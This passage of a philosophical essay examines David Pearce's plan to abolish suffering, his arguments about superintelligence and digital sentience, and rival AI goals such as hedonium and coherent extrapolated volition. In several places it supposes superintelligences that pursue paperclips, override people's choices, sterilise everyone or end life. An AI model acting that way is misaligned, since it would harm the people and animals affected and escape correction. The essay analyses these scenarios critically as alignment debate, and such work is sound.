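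Gene drives also cross borders, so one country could alter a species that its neighbours wanted to leave alone. Pearce hopes for global consent, or at least acquiescence. Tomasik doubts that people will agree, because they still argue about using drives against mosquitoes to save human lives. He finds it almost unimaginable that they would accept much wider use purely for the sake of insects. He would rather encourage human activities that already shrink wild populations, and he guesses that these may have cut the total suffering on Earth by about 10%. His approach requires much less compassion from people, but it does not help the animals that remain.

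Pearce's plan also conflicts with one of his reasons for not fearing AI. In 2020 he argued that an unfriendly digital AI would need surveillance and control of the whole world before it could threaten life, since otherwise somebody could switch off its power. The welfare state for animals would give an AI that surveillance and control. The AI would still pursue whatever goal its programmers gave it even if, as Pearce could reply, it were a tool with no wishes. He accepts that a zombie superintelligence could fill the world with bliss or agony "without any understanding of what it was really doing".

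### From understanding to benevolence

Pearce thinks a full-spectrum superintelligence would have to be kind. He starts from the idea that an intelligent mind represents the world accurately, and that a pig's agony is as objective a fact about the world as the mass of an electron. Pearce holds that to represent this agony fully, a mind must know what it feels like, as well as how the pig's nerves fire and what the pig will do next. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people who see someone else get hurt feel the pain themselves. Agony also motivates whoever feels it to act, as his example of the hot stove was meant to show. So a mind that felt all the agony within its reach would try to end all of it.

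Sociopaths look like an obvious counterexample, since they know about their victims' suffering and don't care. Pearce replies that they know only part of the truth, and that the rest of us aren't much better and are perhaps all "quasi-sociopaths" by posthuman standards.

His conclusion conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The standard example is an AI that is brilliant at making paperclips and has no other goal. In 2013, Pearce argued about this example with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in the comments under *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), a primer that the user crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong.

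Pearce said that paperclips could fascinate a biological mind only through its pleasure centres, so blocking the right brain chemicals would end the fascination, whereas agony is bad in itself. Yudkowsky answered that his hypothetical machine wasn't addicted to paperclips. It accurately modelled how many paperclips each action would produce, and it always chose the action that produced the most. It could predict everything people do and write about pain by modelling the parts of their brains, without feeling pain or caring about it.

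Pearce asked whether a paperclip maximiser that stumbled on consciousness might revise its goal after such a momentous discovery. Yudkowsky thought it would have nothing left to discover. He also pointed out that if understanding a mind means sharing its motives, nobody can understand a conscious paperclip maximiser without wanting to make paperclips.

Yudkowsky has the better case about how machines could behave. To rule out the paperclip maximiser, Pearce needs to show either that a machine can't predict people well without feeling what they feel, or that facts about feelings must control its actions, and he shows neither. He even grants that an AI without feelings could be completely indifferent to ours. His rejection of the orthogonality thesis can therefore apply only to minds that feel what others feel, and those are benevolent almost by definition, because he has made empathy one of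 the criteria. His definition gives no reason to expect that the first very powerful AI will fit it.

Even a mind that fits Pearce's description might not help others. Someone who feels a stranger's pain can tend to the stranger or leave the room, and a mind that can edit itself could switch off the synaesthesia and might feel much better afterward. Pearce would say that it had made itself less intelligent.

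Pearce's own goal makes this worse. He wants descendants for whom pain is physically impossible and eventually inconceivable. He also argues that people can't understand experiences they have never had, however well they reason, just as someone blind from birth can't grasp what seeing is like. If he is right, posthumans who had never suffered couldn't fully represent the agony of an animal on another planet, and they would lose the understanding that was supposed to make them kind. Pearce ends his slides on empathy by asking whether posthumans will share only one another's joys. If so, they would need some other reason to mount the cosmic rescue missions he proposed in 2025.

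The philosopher Joe Carlsmith attacks the related claim that people learn from feeling pain that it is objectively bad. He calls this view meta-ethical hedonism and names Pearce as a prominent advocate of something like it. Carlsmith grants that we know our own pain directly, but argues that we know only how it feels. A nihilist can agree that pain feels awful while denying that anybody ought to do anything about it. If "bad" is defined as that awful feeling, pain is bad by definition, but no one can learn from being in pain whether the definition is correct.

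In Carlsmith's example, Phoebe, a physicist, has publicly refused ever to enter an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan drugs her and puts her in one because her life there will be somewhat more pleasant. Another neighbour sees this and feels strongly that Allan has wronged Phoebe. Carlsmith argues that direct knowledge of pleasure gives no reason to dismiss that feeling. The case is also awkward for a sentience-friendly superintelligence, which would find Phoebe contented if it shared everything she felt inside the machine. If only pleasure and pain moved it, it would side with Allan.

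Carlsmith's objection is about what a mind could be justified in believing. It leaves open whether shared pain would cause a mind to help, even if the mind hadn't learned a moral truth. But then the superintelligence's kindness would depend on how it was built, as defenders of the orthogonality thesis argue.

### The binding problem and digital sentience

Pearce's argument that digital computers will never feel anything depends on the binding problem, the question of how the brain combines separate processes into one experience. When you watch a red ball roll past, different groups of nerve cells handle its colour, shape and motion, yet you see one ball in one scene. Brain damage can partly disrupt this unity. Some patients can't see movement, and others can see only one object at a time.

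Pearce starts from a version of physicalism on which experience is the inner nature of all physical things, so that even simple matter may have a speck of it. A brain's 86 billion nerve cells would then have only separate specks of experience, much as the people of China remain separate minds however much they talk to one another. Pearce thinks ordinary signals between cells could never combine them into one mind, but that quantum mechanics could, because a superposition, in which a system is in several states at once, is itself a single state. He conjectures that superpositions of nerve cells make up each moment of unified experience.

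Digital computers work only because their engineers suppress such effects. Even if every 1 and 0 in a computer's memory had its own speck of experience, Pearce says, no program would combine them into a mind. He sums this up as "No binding = no mind = no pleasure-pain axis", and concludes that a digital superintelligence would have no more moral status than a rock. He allows that quantum computers might have minds in the distant future, but doubts they would feel pleasure or pain.

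The physicist Max Tegmark estimates that the brain's warmth and noise destroy any large superposition within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A nerve cell fires at most about 200 times a second, so some 50 billion of these intervals pass between one signal and the next. Critics of quantum theories of mind conclude that the brain can't use superpositions for anything. Pearce is willing to accept the estimate, and in 2020 he used an even shorter time of 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. He proposes that experience is a very fast series of quantum states that seems continuous, like the frames of a film, and that signals from the eyes only select which frames come next. He doesn't explain how signals that change over thousandths of a second could arrange, within each interval, a superposition that matches a red ball. He says his proposal is "little more than philosophical hand-waving" until someone builds the equipment to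 test it.

The equipment would be a very sensitive interferometer. In existing matter-wave interferometers, each molecule takes two paths at once, and the pattern that many molecules form where the paths rejoin reveals the superposition. Pearce predicts that a future device could look for such effects inside a working brain. Most scientists would expect it to find noise, but he expects states whose structure matches what the person is seeing. Finding only noise would be strong evidence against his theory. A match would be astonishing and would show how brains achieve binding, but it wouldn't show that nothing else can achieve it. Carlsmith, drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers, warns that consciousness and quantum mechanics can both be mysterious without having a common explanation.

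Functionalists think a mind depends on what its parts do, not on what they are made of. Chalmers defends this by imagining that surgeons replace a patient's nerve cells one at a time with chips that pass on the same signals. She would talk and act as before throughout, so it's hard to believe that her experience would fade. Pearce replies that this assumes only the signals matter, when the chemistry of carbon and water might matter too. He also objects that functionalists can't claim both that a program is a conscious state and that it generates one. He is right about that, but they can drop the word "generates" and keep the theory.

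Much recent research on AI consciousness starts from functionalism. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues drew up 14 indicators of consciousness from leading scientific theories. They found no strong candidate among the AI systems of the time and no obvious technical barrier to building one. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic inserted concepts directly into the internal activity of language models, and the best models detected and identified them about a fifth of the time. Pearce could accept both results, since they concern what a system does and he denies that function alone is enough for feeling.

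Tomasik argues that even sceptics should allow some chance that computers can suffer, and that this chance could outweigh other considerations because there may be so many machines. Suppose the chance is 5%, and that if machines can suffer, the future will contain 1,000 times as much machine suffering as biological suffering. The expected amount of machine suffering is then 50 times the biological amount. With these made-up numbers, Pearce could treat machines as the smaller problem only if he put the chance below 1 in 1,000. That would be remarkable confidence in an untested idea that he himself calls a "conjecture" in a talk subtitled "Why epistemic humility matters". He also told Joy that if digital computers can have unified minds that feel pleasure and pain, his project "would be transformed". The calculation gives Pearce a strong reason to want other people working on the question,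 though it doesn't show how to prevent machine suffering.

### What recent AI can and can't settle

When Pearce wrote his criteria in 2012, his example of current AI was Watson, IBM's quiz-show computer. He argued that reading other minds depends on a unified model of the world and that language is itself a social skill, so a rogue AI would be vulnerable to "the low cunning of Machiavellian apes", or humans. But he thought it was probably safest to stay agnostic about whether machines would ever match these abilities. In 2025 he told Joy that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had left him as "blindsided" as everyone else. He added that zombie AI would soon argue for ending suffering more convincingly than he could.

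In 2012 Pearce illustrated the difference between a narrow talent and a grasp of what matters by contrasting people who can calculate calendar dates with Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture. By late 2026, machines that he regards as savants have done work like Perelman's, solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

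This progress counts against his suggestion that language, general reasoning and insight into other people need a mind that feels, since persuading someone takes a good idea of what they believe and want. The progress counts less against his observation that a bumblebee outclassed the walking robots of the time in unfamiliar surroundings, because writing proofs doesn't test how well a machine handles such surroundings.

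Pearce argues that consciousness must have effects, because otherwise we couldn't talk about it. But language models now talk about it at length, and he thinks they aren't conscious. He could answer that they learned to do so from conscious people. That's a fair reply, but it means that fluent talk about experience is no longer good evidence that the speaker has any. Fluency also can't prove him wrong about digital sentience, because a machine with feelings and one without could write the same sentences.

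Machines may acquire every ability on Pearce's list except experience itself. If they do, he could still say that digital AI isn't full-spectrum, but no one could infer from that what it can't do. He assured Joy that there would be "no zombie putsch or paperclip explosion". In his earlier papers, he based that confidence partly on the idea that machines would understand people too poorly to outwit them, an idea that is now among the weakest parts of his case.

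## Choosing a goal for superintelligence: gradients of bliss, hedonium or extrapolated volition

Designers who could build a superintelligence that reliably pursued any goal would still have to choose one. Pearce would have it raise the hedonic set-points of all sentient beings while protecting those who already exist. His goal has three main rivals:

- Minimise suffering, as negative utilitarians advise.
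- Maximise happiness minus suffering, as classical utilitarians advise. A powerful enough machine might do this by turning all the matter it could reach into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Pearce usually calls it utilitronium.
- Carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). This is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, wherever those improved wishes agree.

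### Four futures

Four imaginary futures, with invented numbers, show how far these goals diverge. Future A is empty. In B, ten billion people live on gradients of bliss, with 80 units of happiness each. C consists of hedonium. D resembles today, with ten billion people who each have 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
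| A: empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: gradients of bliss | 8 × 10¹¹ | 0 | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| C: hedonium | 10²⁰ | 0 | 10²⁰ |
| D: like today | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

Classical utilitarians rank the futures by the last column, which gives C, B, D, A. Strict negative utilitarians look only at suffering, so A, B and C tie, and all three beat D. Lexical negative utilitarians break the tie by happiness, which gives C, B, A, D and puts hedonium first again. CEV gives no ranking until someone carries out the extrapolation.

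Pearce wants future B, but none of these utilitarian rules ranks it first on its own, so he needs something else to rule out A and C.

Suppose that B carries a one-in-a-million risk that suffering returns, and that 10¹² units of it would follow. B's expected suffering is then 10⁶ units, a ten-thousandth of the suffering in D. This would barely change how classical utilitarians value B. But both kinds of negative utilitarian now prefer A to B, because they think happiness can break a tie but can't make up for any suffering. If hedonium carries some such risk too, they prefer the empty future to every other option.

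### The world-destruction argument

Critics have long used this implication against negative utilitarianism. If only suffering counts, they say, anyone who could painlessly kill everybody ought to do it. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) traces the objection to Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own theory in 1955, and to R. N. Smart, who stated it in English in 1958.

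Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians have the same problem. They would have to kill the ten billion happy people in B if that were the way to get C. Once they counted animals, they might also prefer A to D, because an empty world would have the higher total if suffering in D outweighed happiness. Two experts whom Knutsson cites rated the lives of caged laying hens at −8 and −7 on a scale from −10 to 10. He adds that killing to prevent harm, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, usually seems less objectionable than killing to make room for happier beings.

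This is a good answer to classical utilitarians, and Knutsson aims it mainly at them. It doesn't help Pearce answer people who think killing everyone for either reason would be monstrous.

Pearce doesn't deny that non-existence would have been better than life as evolution made it. His replies are mostly practical. He told Joy that "the world has no OFF switch". He also argues that persuading people to stop having children won't work, because those who ignore the advice will be the ones who leave descendants. In *High-Tech Jainism* (2014), an essay for The World Transformed, he argues that suffering itself endangers life, since tormented people with access to terrible weapons are more likely to decide that sentience was a mistake, while people who love life will try to preserve it. An extinct civilisation couldn't help suffering animals on other planets, and the same essay says that a blissful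 one would make a catastrophic mistake if it turned inward and left them to their fate.

These are good reasons for a human negative utilitarian not to plot to end life, but they are much weaker for a superintelligence, which might be able to build the missing off switch. It could sterilise everyone at once, so that no minority kept having children. It could also end life on Earth first and then send unfeeling machines on the rescue missions.

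### High-tech Jainism

In his February 2026 talk, Pearce warned about both an abolitionist superintelligence and a classical utilitarian one, which might spread hedonium through the cosmos in an "apocalyptic" shockwave. The year before, he had told Joy that negative utilitarianism was less dangerous than classical utilitarianism because it wouldn't oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation to make hedonium. That is true of strict negative utilitarianism, which is indifferent between B and C, but not of the lexical version, the label he accepted in the same answer.

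His remedy for both dangers is "high-tech Jainism", which means writing the sanctity of all sentient life into law and computer code. Jains try not to harm any living thing, and some sweep the ground ahead of them to avoid treading on insects. The name is partly branding. In an interview with Metanaissance (2023), Pearce said that it spares him accusations of "plotting Armageddon" and makes clear he wants to end predation without killing predators.

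In the same interview he explained how a negative utilitarian can support such a rule. He thinks that, "given the frailties of human nature", treating life as sacred usually leads to less suffering, even though he doesn't think it literally is sacred. Some philosophers call this indirect utilitarianism, but Pearce says it is just negative utilitarianism, correctly applied.

This is convincing for laws that people must obey, because people who feel entitled to kill for the greater good have a terrible record. The case is harder to make for code, because a superintelligence may not share our frailties. Suppose the rule leads to B, with 10⁶ units of expected suffering. Without the rule, an abolitionist machine aims for A but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a blunder that causes 10¹⁰ units. Its expected suffering is 10⁷ units, so a negative utilitarian should write the rule. If the chance of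 a blunder is below one in ten thousand, they should leave it out. Pearce's reason for restraining the machine therefore weakens as the machine becomes less likely to blunder.

Pearce can still justify the rule to designers who don't know how good their machine will be. They would have to make it unconditional, since a machine that treated it as a rule of thumb would drop it once its calculations favoured killing. This is coherent, just as it is coherent for a man who expects to get drunk to give a friend his car keys and tell her not to return them, whatever he says later. But an unconditional rule has a drawback by Pearce's own standard, because the machine couldn't put down a dying deer that it had no means of treating.

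A ban on killing would also not rule out A, because a machine could protect every existing creature, prevent all births and wait for the living to die out. Pearce's plan for wild animals already gives AI the contraceptives and gene drives to do this. To prevent it, the code would have to protect the future of sentient life as well as its present members, but negative utilitarianism gives no reason to want more lives for their own sake.

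The code would also have to define sentient life. Pearce thinks digital machines can't grasp what sentience is, so programmers would have to list outward signs of it, such as a certain kind of nervous system. He would include bees. Any sentient animal missing from the list would be unprotected.

### The case for hedonium

Some classical utilitarians would regard a rule against hedonium as a huge waste. If only pleasure is good in itself, we should arrange matter in whatever way yields the most pleasure, and people are unlikely to be the best arrangement. In the example, C contains 125 million times as much happiness as B.

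In his 2020 paper, Pearce is fairer to hedonium than one might expect. Hedonium seems unfriendly because making it would destroy every existing creature, but he points out that this objection assumes that selves last over time, which he doubts. He also suspects that we don't know what we're missing, and writes that shooting up heroin would be no more fun than taking aspirin by comparison.

The usual objection is that hedonium might contain no happy lives. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes simulating the moment when a man proposes to his girlfriend and she says yes, and running it on a loop. This could take much less computing power than simulating the whole relationship. A thousand isolated people might also take less than a village of a thousand, because people who interact have to keep track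 of one another's minds. The most efficient pleasure to simulate might be that of a butterfly sipping nectar from the same marigold forever.

A utilitarian could answer that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness may require something like a life, with memories and plans. The essay replies that someone who would stop trying to raise GDP if it no longer tracked welfare doesn't fundamentally value GDP. Likewise, someone who would reject hedonium if it turned out to contain no lives already values something other than pleasure. This should persuade anyone who recoils from the butterfly, but it won't persuade a utilitarian who would choose it. The essay's only response to that view is to call it "pretty absurd".

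Pearce's own case for gradients over hedonium rests more on caution than on principle. In 2014 he argued that raising hedonic set-points preserves critical insight and social responsibility, and doesn't force a choice between the values of Christians and Muslims or of Manchester United and Manchester City supporters. But he allowed that posthumans might one day choose hedonium anyway. His theory of mind implies that hedonium made out of digital computers would feel nothing, so C would really be A.

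### Extrapolated volition

CEV is meant to avoid choosing among such theories in advance. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

The AI would extend this to everyone and to much harder questions. It would model what each person would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were more like the person they wish to be and had grown up further alongside other people, and then look for agreement. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it would leave people's options open where their wishes diverged. Within two days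 of writing this, Yudkowsky decided that the rules for weighing agreement might not belong in the AI's starting instructions. He wanted CEV to be only an "initial dynamic", which could replace itself with whatever system the extrapolated wishes favoured.

In his later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he keeps the basic idea but considers CEV far too difficult for a first attempt. He says people should first build a more limited AI that gets humanity out of immediate danger.

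In 2020 Pearce objected that CEV may have no unique result. Most people's values are muddled and contradictory, and even people who accepted CEV would disagree about what it required, so they would need a "meta-CEV" to settle that. Arbital replies that an AI needn't reconcile everything. It could stop people from being turned into paperclips, since almost nobody wants that, and leave them to disagree about pizza toppings. This addresses conflicting wishes but doesn't settle which method of extrapolation to use, and Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones.

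Pearce also suspects that CEV could lead to hedonium. If people ultimately want only pleasure, fully informed people might ask for as much of it as possible. But if nearly everyone would want this after hearing every argument, it is hard to say that CEV would have failed them. If a substantial minority would be horrified, Yudkowsky's 2004 rules would let them block it.

His most important objection is that CEV consults only humans. Yudkowsky answers that humans can decide to include others. In 2004 he left the extrapolated majority to decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, and said we might come to see caging them as a crime. Arbital adds that animals' own extrapolated wishes could be horrible, and might include ruling over other suffering animals. It also argues that even a small group of people who strongly opposed animal cruelty should be able to stop it, because hardly anyone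 in a world with superintelligence would gain much from hurting animals.

That sounds right for factory farming, since people who could have identical meat without slaughter would have little reason to insist on slaughter. Wild animals are different because some people love wilderness and want lions to keep hunting. A rule that lets a passionate minority block changes could protect that hunting as well as protecting farmed pigs.

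Giving strong minorities so much influence is also risky. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in one method, in which people bargain over the future and a lottery makes one of them dictator if they can't agree. If 1% want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the rest. They would rather have nothing, so the 1% can demand almost anything. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the lottery as a starting point. CEV's designers would need a method that lets a minority protect pigs without rewarding threats.

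Pearce grants that CEV aims to avoid imposing one group's values on everyone. He offers higher set-points as an alternative or a complement. He says they are neutral between religions and moral theories, but admits in the 2014 essay that they don't suit people who oppose changing set-points in principle. Yudkowsky would probably see the proposal as another attempt to program an AI with "Four Great Moral Principles" without asking what happens if they are wrong. He refused to write even a bill of rights into CEV, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong.

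If suffering is as evidently bad as Pearce says, well-informed people should recognise this, and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would then lead to much of his programme. If he is mistaken, CEV might avoid the mistake. He therefore has a reason to prefer CEV, provided that it works. His best reason to hesitate is that it might not work, and a selfish majority could then leave animals with nothing, whereas his own rule would protect them from the start.

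### People who refuse

Pearce says he wants to end "involuntary" suffering, which implies that adults may keep their own pain if they wish. His negative utilitarianism makes no such exception, because it counts every experience below hedonic zero. Neither does his 2025 remark to Joy that today's humans should be "reprogrammed or retired". In his 2026 slides, he asks whether there is any difference between the two. There obviously is for someone who wants neither, because a retired person has died or left no successors, while a reprogrammed person goes on living with a mind that someone else chose.

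High-tech Jainism would protect the lives of people who refuse, but wouldn't necessarily let them keep refusing. Pearce did imagine a place for them when he told Joy that the world's last unpleasant experience might occur among "ideological holdouts on a Reservation", like John the Savage in *Brave New World*. But he called this scenario fanciful and described the holdouts as victims of an ideology or a personality disorder, which is not how one usually describes people whose consent matters.

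Even a generous reservation wouldn't solve the problem of children. A woman can accept her own migraines, but a daughter who inherits them suffers involuntarily. To end all involuntary suffering, someone would have to stop the holdouts from having unedited children. Pearce mostly relies on parents' free choices, although in 2014 he also mentioned "top-down medical paternalism" as a possible influence. If adults could one day edit their own genomes quickly, as he hopes, one compromise would be to give every child a high set-point and let them lower it when they grew up, though the holdouts would object that this still overruled their choice as parents.

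A different kind of negative utilitarianism would give their objection more weight. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) proposes reducing the frustration of two needs, not to suffer and not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed". Where helping some people would frustrate others, he postpones the decision for fuller ethical analysis. This applies to the holdouts and their future children, so his theory doesn't settle their case, but it explains why refusal should count.

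CEV doesn't guarantee a right to refuse either. Yudkowsky says you should stop when a friend has heard your argument and still disagrees, but his AI could override a person's present choice if that person's wiser self would be horrified by it. He also accepts that an extrapolated majority might coerce a minority. His main safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", a person who would look at the outcome before the AI acted and could only approve it or shut the AI down.

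### Animals in recent alignment documents

Non-human welfare has begun to appear in the rules for AI companies, though in a minor role. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI. Companies that sign must consider "non-human welfare", among other examples, when they list possible systemic risks. But it isn't one of the four risks that the code specifically names: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. To count as systemic, a risk must also be specific to highly capable models and significantly affect the EU market. Advice on packing more hens into a shed would probably fail that test, however many hens it harmed, because less capable models could give it too.

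Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, which Fortune (2026) quotes, says that the company wants neither to overstate nor to dismiss the likelihood that Claude's welfare matters morally. Pearce would regard Claude as no more sentient than a rock. *Claude's Constitution* also warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals. An AI trained on a clause about the sanctity of life might likewise not always follow it.

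Some animal advocates now work on this directly. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, a post in an Anima International newsletter, defines "animal welfare alignment" as teaching AIs to give animals appropriate moral weight. It argues that AIs will eventually make most decisions about animals, so shaping AIs' values before then may be our last chance to influence animals' welfare.

The post mentions animals bred or engineered to enjoy life in factory farms. If farmers raised such hens in constant bliss and killed them painlessly, an AI that cared only about suffering would have no reason to object. Pearce wants to outlaw animal farming, but to object to farming these hens, he would have to appeal to the sanctity of their lives.
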